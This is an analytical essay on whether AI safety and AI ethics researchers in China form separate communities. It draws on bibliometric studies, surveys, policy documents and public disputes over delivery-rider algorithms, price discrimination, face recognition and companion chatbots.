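Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been writing since 2015 about machines that surpass the human brain. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on technical countermeasures against the risks of artificial general intelligence. He signed the pause letter, but later said that the right response to danger was to build stronger shields, not blunter spears. Despite his public statements, his academy has not produced much safety research.

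Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does a great deal of safety research. He talks about the gap between safety and capability, and building systems to be safe from the start instead of repairing them afterwards. In the essay's account, neither man emphasises fairness or labour in his public statements on risk.

Zhang Bo, who helped found the field of AI in China, is harder to assign to one community. He has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a consciousness of its own. But in 2022 he called the existing faults of AI an immediate worry, citing algorithmic bias and deepfakes. He said people had expected to lose control of machines only when machines became as clever as humans, but had already lost it while machines were still crude. He meant that engineers can't predict or explain what a neural network does, so in his view biased software and runaway software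 have the same cause. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he benefits if people worry about either problem.

Many scholars of present harms have little reason to mention catastrophe. The sociologists Chen Long and Sun Ping, for example, are known for fieldwork among food delivery riders, on how platforms' software sets their routes, deadlines and pay. Their work doesn't depend on whether a future model might copy itself. Their silence on catastrophic risk doesn't mean they reject it, just as Zhou's silence on delivery riders doesn't show contempt for them. But scholars who never need each other's work can form separate communities without any hostility.

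That possibility is the main reason not to rely on Zeng and Xue. A ministry, a UN body and a foreign conference will often invite the same famous scholar because the others already have. Outsiders then narrow the selection further. The newsletter essay is about scientists who speak often on safety, and MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against superintelligence, looked for encouraging statements when it compiled *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Each step leaves out less prominent researchers. ForesightSafety Bench has 21 authors, and only Zeng has a public record on both subjects of the kind described here. A doctoral student who worked on its robot scenarios may never have read a paper on hiring discrimination.

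## Studies of Chinese publications and online debate

Publication records cover thousands of researchers who never advise a ministry or sign a public statement. The usual method for finding communities in these records is easiest to explain using Roytburg and Miller's study of international conferences, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

### Sorting 6,442 papers

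Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine cover machine learning, language processing or AI in general, and the other three specialise in AI ethics or in secure and trustworthy machine learning. They kept every paper that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to check the titles and abstracts and remove papers that were mainly about other topics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

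A paper's label depends on its score, which is the number of safety keyword matches divided by the total number of keyword matches. A paper with only safety terms scores 1 and counts as pure safety, while one with only ethics terms scores 0. A paper with four safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.8 and counts as mixed. Each author also gets a score, based on all their papers together.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
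|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| All authors | 9,634 (46.5%) | 7,264 (35.1%) | 3,792 (18.3%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

They then built a network of authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together. Members of the same group accounted for 83.1% of collaborations. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

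The bottom row of the table sits awkwardly with these figures, because just over half of the authors in the network had worked on both subjects. The three percentages also fit together almost exactly if the network contains only two groups. So Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left the mixed authors out of this calculation or to have assigned each of them to a side. If they left them out, the 83.1% describes only the more specialised half of the field. (On the other hand, one stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed, so the 51% probably exaggerates how many people seriously work on both.)

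### Separation beyond chance

A raw percentage like 83.1% means little without knowing what chance would produce. Suppose that 70% of researchers in a field work on safety and 30% on ethics, and that everyone has the same number of co-authors. If they chose co-authors at random, 49% of ties would join two safety researchers (0.7 × 0.7) and 9% would join two ethicists (0.3 × 0.3), so 58% of ties would be within the same group. An observed 83% would be 25 points above chance, and complete separation would be 42 points above it, so this field would be about 0.60 of the way from chance to complete separation.

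The physicist Mark Newman gave the general formula, which Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, calls the assortativity coefficient:

r = (observed same-group share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

Newman's assortativity coefficient is 0 for random mixing, 1 for complete separation, and negative if people prefer to co-author with the other group. Newman calculates the share of within-group ties expected by chance from each group's share of all co-authorship tie ends rather than its number of members, so a group whose members co-author more counts for more.

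Roytburg and Miller's three percentages imply a chance share of about 51% and a coefficient of about 0.66. Newman got 0.62 for race among heterosexual couples in San Francisco in the early 1990s, and 0.59 for American college football, where teams mostly play others in their own conference. So the safety and ethics authors in this calculation are strongly separated. But the coefficient doesn't distinguish hostility from other causes of separation, such as football conferences being regional.

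Some of the study's other results are also weaker when compared with chance. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. The link between the two fields therefore depends on a few people mostly because prolific authors connect everybody in a network like this, whatever they write about.

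Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. However, the appendix to *Mind the Gap!* gives only 15.0% for pairs of ethicists. On this measure, ethicists are further from one another than from safety researchers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a close-knit ethics community.

Roytburg and Miller don't report results by country, so nobody can tell from their figures whether authors in China divide in the same way. They have released their code and data, so someone could add each author's employer. But many Chinese researchers have the same name in roman letters, and a program that merged two of them into one person could create a false link between safety and ethics.

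The keywords would need changing too. The ethics list includes privacy, content moderation, hate speech and misinformation, which Chinese regulators routinely put under 安全. Roytburg and Miller also instructed the language model not to count protection from traditional cybersecurity threats as AI safety. Their method would therefore classify a Beijing engineer who filters harmful content as an ethicist and exclude a colleague who defends networks, though both might say they work on 安全.

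### Chinese journal articles on 伦理

Studies of Chinese-language publications have mostly examined scholars' concerns rather than their collaborations. Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, searched CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic journals, for 人工智能伦理 (AI ethics) and kept only articles from journals in a leading social-science index. This left 262 articles, nearly all from 2019 and 2020.

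Privacy came up most often (99 times), followed by equality (95) and threats to human agency (88). Responsibility (58), security (50) and unemployment (41) came up less often. The agency category combines questions about whether a machine can be a moral agent with questions about what happens if machines overtake people. Nearly half of the security entries concerned national security issues such as an arms race or hostile propaganda.

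Zhu describes one group of scholars with short-term concerns, who want existing systems to obey existing principles, and another with long-term concerns about artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. This is the closest parallel in the Chinese studies to the English-language divide, but Zhu didn't count the members of each group or check whether the groups cite or co-author with each other. The debate Zhu reports is within the long-term group, where some insist that humans must stay at the centre of ethics and others draw on Confucianism, Buddhism and Taoism to make room for AI as a moral agent. Zhu doesn't present the short-term scholars as critics in this debate.

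Open criticism of any kind may be hard to find in these journals. When the articles named a company as an example of unethical AI, it was usually foreign. Google appeared 41 times and Facebook 32, while ByteDance appeared eight times and Baidu five. Zhu wonders whether authors avoid domestic scandals or editors filter them out.

*Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics*, Nan Jiang's 2025 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, makes a larger comparison, between 844 articles by authors in China and 598 by authors in the European Union, all from 2015 to 2024. The Chinese search combined 人工智能 (AI) with either 伦理 or 道德 (morality). Jiang then used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label whether each article discussed each of 29 topics.

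Autonomy and privacy ranked high in both regions. The Chinese authors paid more attention to security and "uncontrollability" (不可控性), while the European authors paid more attention to transparency, fairness and inclusivity. Over the decade, uncontrollability faded from the European articles, and fairness, privacy and transparency became more common in the Chinese ones. If these results are right, Chinese authors who write under the heading of ethics discuss loss of control more than European ethicists do, without neglecting fairness.

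The results are not very reliable, though. Jiang labelled 78 articles by hand to check the model, and it did worst on recent papers, especially Chinese ones. Of the 844 Chinese articles, 693 date from 2020 or later. Jiang's correction for errors was also crude. It multiplied each "yes" by the model's rate of correct answers for that topic and block of papers, then rounded the result back to yes or no. This left a topic unchanged if the model was right at least half the time and otherwise removed it from the whole block. Large differences between the regions may still hold, but small ones shouldn't be trusted. Jiang attributes the Chinese interest in security partly to Confucian ideas of social stability, but this is a guess that can't be tested with the data.

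### WeChat and Zhihu

Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021), in *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, collected 395 articles from public accounts on WeChat, the country's main messaging app, and 372 posts from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. They searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality" and stopped at the end of 2020. Researchers wrote 47.1% of the WeChat articles, and members of the general public wrote 65.3% of the Zhihu posts.

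On WeChat, the leading concerns were responsibility (18.1%), privacy (16.5%) and bias (16.1%). On Zhihu, the most common concern was the future of humanity, often discussed with reference to science fiction. Jobs came second at 11.7%, and privacy and bias together made up less than 8%.

The division in the Chinese debate is between professionals and the public, and it does not match the English-speaking split between safety and ethics. Zhihu users combined the safety camp's fear of machines that surpass humans with the ethics camp's concern for workers. Some argued in Marxist terms that the outcome depends on who owns the machines. Mao (2022), in a summary under the same title, describes a single anxiety about a future in which AI threatens both people's jobs and their humanity.

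Part of the difference between the platforms may come from the coding. The two researchers compared notes on 20 listings from each platform, then apparently coded one platform apiece, so if one coded more strictly, that would look like a difference in opinion between the platforms. Mao and Shi-Kupfer also point out that censors, paid commenters and official guidance shape what appears on Chinese social media. All the posts predate ChatGPT, and Zhihu users who thought of runaway AI as a film plot in 2017 have since had several years of news about actual systems.

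### Policy documents and extreme risk

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents they had gathered in April 2024. They read each one line by line, marked passages about particular risks, and judged how far the two countries agreed. They found strong overlap on reliability and on telling users how a system works, moderate overlap on bias, robustness, explainability, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak overlap on privacy.

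Bias and dangerous capabilities both landed in the middle, so the comparison gives no sign that Chinese documents cover one at the other's expense. But it couldn't easily have shown a domestic split, because Siddiqui and colleagues pooled texts from ministries, companies, a standards committee and legal scholars into one Chinese position. If two rival groups had each written half of the documents, the pooled position would just look broad.

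They also found an example of misleading labels in a CAICT benchmark, which put hazardous chemicals under content security, in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. Anyone classifying the topics by heading would count this one as censorship, but an American tester would probably treat a chatbot's advice on dangerous chemicals as misuse and ask how much it adds to what a search engine already provides.

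*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) examines Chinese debate about catastrophic risk. It reports that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars have voiced concern about existential risk. One of those it quotes is Zeng Yi, whom it identifies as director of a centre for AI ethics and governance, so a search for extreme risk also leads to people in ethics posts. "Minority" is a judgement based on selected statements rather than a count, and the scholars who said nothing may hold any view.

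### The missing 安全 literature

Zhu, Jiang, and Mao and Shi-Kupfer all selected their material using the word for ethics, and two of the three studies also used "morality". This is reasonable for studying ethics, but it makes their samples nearly useless for finding a separate safety community.

A search for articles on AI 伦理 alone cannot show whether the same scholars also write about AI 安全. Suppose Chinese scholars have published 1,000 articles on 伦理 and 3,000 on 安全. The search returns the same 1,000 articles whether the two sets have no authors in common or exactly the same authors. Some of those articles mention loss of control, so in either case the researcher reports that Chinese scholars worry about both present harms and catastrophe.

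Zhu recognized part of the problem, warning that the search would miss scholars who write about 治理 (governance) instead of 伦理. Searching for 安全 would not solve this on its own, because many of the results would be about ordinary network security, industrial accidents and content filtering.

Only seven of Zhu's 262 articles had an author from the hard sciences, as expected from a social-science index. But Jiang also searched a science index, which supplied only 158 of the 2,339 Chinese hits before trimming (7%). The European search, in a different database, found 444 science papers out of 879 (51%). This suggests that philosophers, lawyers and other social scientists write the overwhelming majority of Chinese-language work on AI ethics. Many Chinese computer scientists publish in English, at the kind of conference that Roytburg and Miller studied. None of the three studies therefore covers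 both the computer scientists' English papers and the philosophers' Chinese articles.

This gap is the best quantitative reason to suspect that safety and ethics form two communities in China. However, it separates disciplines and languages, so a philosopher who studies superintelligence would be on the same side as one who studies privacy.

### Asking the researchers

A survey could include researchers regardless of what they call their work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) offers a possible model, though it compares machine-learning researchers with the American public, not Chinese researchers with one another. Each respondent rated the importance of five governance problems, drawn at random from thirteen. The two groups differed especially widely on preventing the risks of competition between the United States and China in AI. The researchers gave less weight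 than the public to value alignment, a typical safety problem, and to unemployment and bias in hiring, two typical ethics problems. They gave slightly more weight to failures of critical systems, bias in criminal justice and self-driving cars. These differences don't match the division between safety and ethics, so people's priorities need not follow the two camps even where the camps have names.

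Those are group averages, but whether safety and ethics form rival communities depends on how individual researchers rate both concerns. The concerns compete if researchers who rate alignment highly tend to rate hiring bias low, but if the same people rate both highly, they are just more worried than their colleagues. The 2023 Beijing poll on the pause letter can't show which is true in China, because it combined ethics and safety in one answer.

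### A direct test

None of these studies measures whether Chinese experts on catastrophic risk and Chinese experts on present harms form separate groups. The data for a reasonable test mostly exist, and the design might go like this:

1. Choose people by where they work, not by the words they use. Take everyone at an institution in mainland China with at least two papers on the risks of AI since 2020, from Chinese journals, international conferences and preprint sites. Match each person's Chinese and English publications by name in characters, employer and email address.
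2. Label the papers by the harm they discuss. Readers fluent in Chinese would code a sample of abstracts with the words 安全 and 伦理 blanked out, so that the heading can't decide the answer. Content control and ordinary cybersecurity need categories of their own, or they will swamp everything else. A language model could label the rest, after passing a check on recent Chinese papers in particular.
3. Measure co-authorship and citation with Newman's coefficient, and count the authors who work on both subjects instead of dropping them. Then read the citations that cross between the groups, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did for English-language papers, to see whether the authors use each other's work or attack it.
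4. Compare the result with chance inside each discipline. Engineers mostly write with engineers, so shuffling the labels across the whole network would find a "split" between safety and ethics that is really one between engineering and philosophy. Shuffling only among engineers, and only among philosophers, removes that effect.
5. Run the same procedure on authors in the United States and Britain. A coefficient of 0.4 for China would be hard to interpret without a figure made in the same way.
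6. Survey the same authors anonymously. Ask them to divide an imaginary research budget between, say, discrimination, labour, privacy, biological weapons and loss of control, and then ask whether attention to any of these harms work on the others.

The evidence would point to rival communities if safety and ethics researchers were highly separated even within disciplines, cited each other with hostility and had very unequal budgets. High separation would instead suggest specialists who seldom meet if the two groups had fairly even budgets and cited each other favourably or not at all. If most of the separation disappeared at the fourth step, the division between safety and ethics would mainly reflect how universities divide their departments.

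The survey would be the hardest part to carry out. Chinese academics may be reluctant to criticise colleagues' priorities in writing, even anonymously, and those who respond may differ from those who don't. The budget question avoids some of this reluctance, since respondents can allocate nothing to loss of control without criticising the people who study it.

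## Public controversies over algorithms

Chinese academics may hesitate to criticise each other's priorities, but journalists, lawyers and sociologists in China have openly criticised technology companies for years. Disputes over delivery riders, pricing, face recognition and AI companions show who complains about present harms and how officials respond.

### Delivery riders

On 8 September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* (人物, "People"), which belongs to a state-owned publisher, ran a long investigation of food delivery. Its reporters spent six months interviewing riders, company staff, police officers and social scientists. The left-wing collective Chuang translated the article as *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020). According to the article, Meituan, one of the two dominant delivery companies, allowed riders at most an hour for a three-kilometre trip in 2016 and only 38 minutes by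 2018. Late riders lost pay, so they sped, ran red lights and rode against the traffic. The companies used riders' data to refine the system, so riders who made up time by breaking the law may have helped to justify the next cut in the time limit.

Sun Ping, a sociologist who studies platform labour, told *Renwu* that riders' lawbreaking was an "inverse algorithm", a practice the software's control forced on them. She considered shrinking time limits the main cause of the rise in accidents.

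More than three million people viewed the article on Weibo within a month. The day after it was published, Meituan gave riders eight extra minutes to make deliveries. Its rival Ele.me let customers offer to wait longer, which critics said shifted the company's responsibility onto customers. *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020), in the business magazine Caixin, presented these concessions as modest. State television took the riders' side, and Bai Yansong, one of its best-known presenters, called on the companies to treat riders as people, not machines.

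*How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) reports that in July 2021 seven government bodies, including the CAC, told delivery companies to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to set targets and to use a "moderate algorithm" (算法取中) instead. A month later the CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms. Most of the draft concerned news feeds, videos and shopping, but one article covered software that assigns work.

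### The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms

The final rules took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 20 requires companies that use algorithms to dispatch workers to protect those workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay, hours and rewards (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by DigiChina, 2022). Other articles require companies to explain roughly how their algorithms work, let users switch off personalised recommendations, and keep minors away from addictive or dangerous content.

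A company that breaks the articles on disclosure or the off switch can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $16,000), a trivial sum for a large platform. The rules set no fine of their own for breaches of the articles on minors, older people, workers and prices, and refer officials to other laws instead. The CAC and its partners also deleted the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

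Article 7 makes companies responsible for algorithm 安全 and requires them to have systems for this, including ethics review (科技伦理审查), data protection and measures against fraud. A scandal about working conditions helped shape a regulation that treats ethics review as part of 安全.

The article on workers made Meituan and Ele.me describe their dispatch systems in the CAC's public algorithm registry. Meituan wrote that it calculates four delivery times and shows the longest. An employee of one of the companies confirmed to Sheehan and Du that changing the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority.

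### Whether riders gained

A year after the 2021 documents, two staff members of China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group that tracked strikes, wrote in Asian Labour Review's *Reining in the Giants* that the companies now allowed more time only in abnormal conditions, such as storms, traffic jams and slow restaurants. This did not affect time limits for ordinary orders, which had been getting shorter since 2016. The new policies also left most riders without an employer. A Beijing rider named Shao, injured in a traffic accident, found that he was tied to five companies, for his orders, wages, insurance, taxes and uniform. After two years and five legal proceedings, he had not established an employment relationship with any of them.

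Regulators tried again in November 2024 with a three-month campaign against harmful platform algorithms. China Daily's *Chinese authorities tackle algorithmic exploitation of delivery workers* (2024) lists squeezed delivery times, undisclosed rules, repetitive recommendations and price discrimination among the campaign's targets. Companies had to examine themselves first, and officials then verified the results, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues*. The legal information site Delilegal describes the campaign as a response to Zhong Shanshan, the billionaire chairman of the bottled-water company Nongfu Spring, who had called for more transparent algorithms.

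In March 2025, a month after the campaign ended, Meituan riders in Guang'an, Sichuan, went on strike. The company had introduced a feature that made them deliver to several addresses on one order, according to Global Voices' *Hong Kong workers strike against the algorithmic exploitation of Keeta* (2025).

The later changes have been more substantial. Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late* reports that Meituan began replacing late fines with a points system in one city in December 2024 and had extended this to 22 cities by August 2025. In September 2025, Ele.me agreed with its riders to phase out the fines. A rider named Li told China Daily that he used to get as many as 12 orders at once and now gets six or seven, with no late penalties since early 2026. In Shanghai, a traffic police officer quoted by City News Service linked the old time limits to riders' traffic violations, and the outlet reports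 that violations and accidents have fallen since a new algorithm came in.

In August 2026 three platforms announced that they would pause delivery countdowns while riders wait at red lights, according to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026). Parts of Suzhou already had such a system. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) quotes a rider there as saying that there is no longer any need to run red lights. Researchers and reporters had described that need six years earlier.

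Riders are probably under less time pressure than in 2020. But most of the evidence comes from state media and the companies, which have an incentive to quote contented riders. A rider who is paid by the order and delivers half as many may also earn less. The government doesn't regard the problem as solved. In April 2026 the Party and the State Council issued guidance that called for fair pay and standard contracts and set a 2027 target for broadly standardising labour practices, according to The Star's *China formalises labour rules for gig workers on online platforms* (2026).

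The labour ministry followed on 8 October with draft rules for gig workers. Under the draft, a company could not ban a rider's account or stop sending work without human review, and would have 48 hours to answer a complaint about pay, hours or a ban, according to Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules* (2026). The draft would also prohibit algorithmic discrimination. Wang Tianyu, a law scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Yicai Global in *China Proposes First Dedicated Rules to Protect Gig Workers* (2026) that it would establish a principle of "algorithmic fairness". Consultation closed on 8 November. Analysts warned in CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) that financial pressure and weak enforcement could limit the rules' effect.

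### Higher prices for regular customers

The Chinese name for the second grievance, 大数据杀熟, means roughly "using big data to fleece regulars". When a customer's record on a travel or shopping app indicates that she will pay without comparing prices, the app charges her more than it charges a newcomer for the same room or meal.

Article 21 of the 2022 rules forbids companies from using consumers' habits and preferences to charge them "unreasonably" different prices. It uses the language of consumer law, describing the ban as protection of a right to fair trading.

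Nearly three years later, the 2024 campaign again listed price discrimination among internet users' major concerns, so the rule had clearly not ended the complaints. *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies' use of algorithms* (Li, 2024) reports that the campaign also covered discounts aimed at particular groups. A customer normally sees only her own price, so she can't easily tell when she is paying more. A company can also explain a difference as ordinary marketing, such as a coupon for new users, and someone then has to decide whether the difference was unreasonable. It is therefore very hard to tell whether regular customers now pay less, whereas riders can count the minutes they have gained.

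### Guo Bing and the wildlife park

Guo Bing, a law professor in Hangzhou, bought an annual pass to a safari park in 2019. In October the park texted him that pass holders would need a face scan to enter. When he visited, he found staff using their own phones to scan visitors' faces. That month he sued for breach of contract and violation of consumer rights, in what became known as China's first lawsuit over face recognition.

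Sixth Tone's *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China* follows the case and interviews Guo. He wanted the court to strike down the park's 霸王条款 ("overlord clause"), a common Chinese term for a one-sided condition that a business imposes on its customers. The courts granted relief only to Guo. The first court ordered the park to delete his facial data and pay him 1,038 yuan ($158). On 9 April 2021 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld this ruling and ordered the park to delete his fingerprints as well (Ma 2021, *Court upholds ruling in facial recognition case*).

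Neither court examined whether the park could turn away visitors who refused a face scan, Shen reports in *China's first facial-recognition lawsuit comes to an end with new ruling* (2021). Guo, the plaintiff, said the judges avoided the question by finding that he had not consented to face scans, although he and the park both said he had. That finding, he said, meant the court didn't have to decide whether scanning him was legitimate and necessary. He called a verdict that only ordered the deletion of his own data "basically a waste of paper".

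The publicity may have mattered more than the verdict. Lao Dongyan, a criminal law professor at Tsinghua, protested against a face scanner at her housing compound. In March 2021 state television's annual consumer rights programme exposed shops that collected customers' facial data without consent, and many lawsuits followed. The same month, prosecutors in the southern city of Jiangmen began a public interest case against local housing compounds. When Guo had suggested such a case to a friend in a prosecutor's office in 2019, the friend told him the legal basis was too weak.

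Later rules required businesses to obtain separate, explicit consent for a face scan instead of hiding it in their general terms. The rules did not apply to the government's own surveillance system, according to a news report circulated by the Nexa Center, an Italian research centre on the internet. A park employee told a Sixth Tone reporter posing as a customer that face scans were compulsory for annual passes. When the reporter asked whether it was possible to register without one, the answer was "OK", so visitors who knew to ask had gained a choice.

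### Virtual partners for minors

The newest dispute concerns chatbots that play a friend, lover or relative. Several companies had said they would restrict minors' use of open-ended chat, but Chinese reporters found that the special modes for minors were often a formality, with no compulsory identity check, according to a *People's Daily* commentary (2026). The newspaper also accused some "virtual partner" apps of containing pornography and violence and stealing private data. It warned that teenagers used to a partner that always obliges them may be helpless when a real person disappoints them.

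The CAC published draft rules on 27 December 2025. Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, wrote that some extreme incidents reported in the press had made regulation more urgent. Article 3 of the draft refers to preventing 滥用失控, "abuse and loss of control". The drafters presumably meant that chatbot services might get out of hand, not that a chatbot might escape human control.

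The CAC and four other bodies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the four as MIIT, the economic planning commission, the police ministry and the market regulator. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need a parent's or guardian's consent to offer a child under 14 any other human-like companion. For users of all ages, the rules ban verbal abuse and content that encourages self-harm or suicide, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-organised body.

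It is too early to know whether minors are better off. Alibaba and ByteDance withdrew agent features that summer because of the rules, but a ban for minors works only if the age check does, and that was the weak point before. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), writing in a Sun Yat-sen University journal, object that the rules define their key terms poorly and identify vulnerable people by too simple a standard. They would also consider a user's mental state, since a depressed adult may need more protection than a cheerful teenager.

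Some users will also lose something they value. In a survey of 2,903 young Chinese internet users by Tencent's research institute, 56% said they would tell an AI a thought they found hard to share, and 14.4% said they would tell a person. *AI拟人化互动迎来新规范* (2026), the Huanqiu article that reports the survey, also quotes Zhang Linghan, the lawyer behind the Scholars' Proposal, on the risks of emotional dependence and manipulation. Tencent has an interest in AI, and the respondents were adults, so the figures are weak evidence about fourteen-year-olds in particular.

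Duan Zhichao and colleagues (2026), also of Han Kun, read the companion rules together with the ethics review measures from the same spring. They describe one layered system covering chatbots, virtual humans and robots, with ethics review as its foundation. Emotional dependence on chatbots also worries people who study more distant dangers, including the Fudan philosophers.

### The critics and their vocabulary

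The critics in these disputes include magazine reporters, labour sociologists, law professors, television journalists and a water tycoon. They talk about rights, fair pay, fair prices, consent and the power of platforms over people who can't bargain with them. Sun Ping wrote that delivery algorithms mainly reflect "the logic of capitalism", a phrase an American critic of Silicon Valley might use. The resemblance comes partly from direct influence, since she and *Renwu* both cite American scholars.

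The critics quoted here target companies, and in Guo's case a court. None mentions warnings of catastrophic AI risk, let alone dismisses them as a distraction. This is weak evidence of goodwill between people concerned with safety and those concerned with ethics, because the disputes over riders, prices and face scans all began before ChatGPT. Other Chinese critics may have called such warnings a distraction in sources that a search for these four controversies wouldn't find.

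The dispute over companion chatbots is a better test of whether safety and ethics form separate communities, because it began after the pause letter. Zhang, a lawyer whose draft law includes a duty to align general AI, has also warned about these chatbots, but one person can't represent everyone who worries about them.

### Protest, censorship and the state's own algorithms

The public record of these disputes depends on what the authorities tolerate. Sheehan and Du point out that *Renwu* published its article just as the government was turning against the big technology companies. Officials soon stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant and later fined Meituan $530 million. Earlier, in March 2020, the magazine's interview with a doctor who had shared information about the new coronavirus disappeared from the internet within hours.

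Riders who organised had much less freedom than the people who wrote about them. Chen Guojiang ran online chat groups for Beijing riders and arranged small protests against Meituan and Ele.me. Police arrested him in February 2021 for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", five months before the government adopted some of the riders' demands as policy. He appears to have been freed in January 2022, according to CECC (2022), a US congressional commission on China. The commission also cites the August 2021 detention of Fang Ran, a graduate student, as an example of how local authorities treat people who research or defend workers' rights. Sociologists would have known about such cases when deciding how sharply to write about platforms.

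China has only one legal trade union federation. China Labour Bulletin found that company managers chaired some of the federation's new delivery unions, and that ordinary riders had no say in the collective agreements. The Independent's *Hong Kong rights group shuts down after years of advocating for workers* (2025) reports that the Bulletin closed in June 2025, citing debts. The Bulletin had recorded 1,094 strikes and other labour actions in 2021, perhaps 5 to 10% of the real total by an estimate that CECC cites. Its count of riders' protests peaked at 57 in 2018 and then fell to a handful. Its staff attributed the fall to the pandemic and a weak economy, not to better conditions. A low count in such records may therefore be poor evidence that conditions have improved.

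*China Dissent Monitor* (2026), from the American democracy group Freedom House, offers a rough measure of online censorship. Researchers collected 2,970 posts about protests from the video app Douyin between June and December 2025, and two-thirds were gone when they checked again in January 2026. The removal rate was 79% for posts about protests in Xinjiang and 81% for posts that showed violence against protesters. Some users may have deleted their own posts, but the researchers would also have missed any that disappeared before they could collect them. Few of these posts can have been about algorithms, but the figures still suggest that a long magazine article about delivery riders is more likely to stay online than a rider's own video of a strike.

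Criticism of the state's own use of AI is mostly absent from all four disputes. Some criticism of public institutions does get published. Sixth Tone, which belongs to a state media group in Shanghai, quoted Guo calling the court's findings "completely wrong". *Renwu* described police officers who fined riders and then delivered their food for them. But Sixth Tone also notes that limits on face recognition rarely apply to the police and their camera networks, and the rules on algorithms and companions regulate companies' services.

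The largest omission is surveillance in Xinjiang, where the government has used cameras, phone checks and predictive software against Uyghurs and other Muslims. Foreign critics count it among the gravest harms of AI. Even the deleted Xinjiang posts in the Freedom House sample were mostly about labour disputes. Chinese critics can therefore discuss a narrower set of present harms in public than the English-speaking ethics camp, for which police surveillance is a central subject. The harms they can discuss are mainly what companies do to workers, customers and children.

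## Explanations for the absence of a public rivalry

No one has yet found two named camps in China whose members publicly attack each other's priorities, motives and funding, as American researchers did over the pause letter in 2023, though nobody has searched all of Chinese academic writing and social media for such a quarrel. China does have specialists, including some who never meet each other, and its experts argue openly about how fast to develop AI, how strictly to regulate it and whether American warnings are sincere.

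### The cost of quarrelling under the party-state

The Party decides which problems count as national priorities, and experts win places on drafting committees by helping colleagues agree on a text. Geopolitechs describes the drafting of the first AI Safety Governance Framework as a consensus-driven process meant to produce a text that industry would accept. A specialist who wants such a document to cover loss of control can ask for a paragraph on it. Calling the paragraph on discrimination a distraction would gain the specialist nothing and would annoy people whose agreement the drafters need.

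Chinese experts may also have little to gain from arguing publicly. According to Geopolitechs, scholars still debate AI governance intensely but seem to have limited influence on policymaking. The American safety and ethics camps fight partly because legislators and journalists may pick a side. If Chinese officials set priorities among themselves, publicly attacking a rival priority achieves much less.

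Chinese experts do disagree in public, so pressure for consensus can't be the whole explanation. It is more plausible that they avoid belittling anything the leadership has endorsed, which now includes both fairness and human control. That was less true a few years ago. The first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a framework guided by the CAC dates from September 2024, according to a Reuters report in *The Straits Times*, and Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference only in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". In 2019 or 2020 an ethicist could have dismissed runaway AI as science fiction without contradicting any leader, but Zhu's study of journal articles, nearly all from those two years, reports no such attack. Although Zhu wasn't looking for one, ethicists seem to have refrained from such attacks even before the leadership took a position.

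September 2026 was a test from the other direction. When American companies warned of extinction, Beijing called the warnings "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). This gave Chinese ethicists some licence to call catastrophe a distraction from discrimination or low wages, but the best-publicised Chinese objection was that the Americans wanted to hold China back. The evidence is weak, because it covers only a few weeks and Xi continued to call for human control.

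### Charities, donors and effective altruists

The American camps can argue through organisations, including nonprofits that live on donations and can speak freely. In mainland China, foreign charities have needed an official sponsor and police registration to open an office since 2017, and domestic campaigners risk more serious consequences than losing a grant. *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (Zhou, 2026), a hostile account of American AI politics, reports that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, raised its funding for technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. It also reports that METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, announced about $71 million in commitments received within half a year.

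Large donations to AI safety research create careers and give critics a target. Zhou objects that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic in 2021, while Moskovitz's charitable fortune helps pay for research on the dangers of AI. Critics in China have no visible equivalent to object to.

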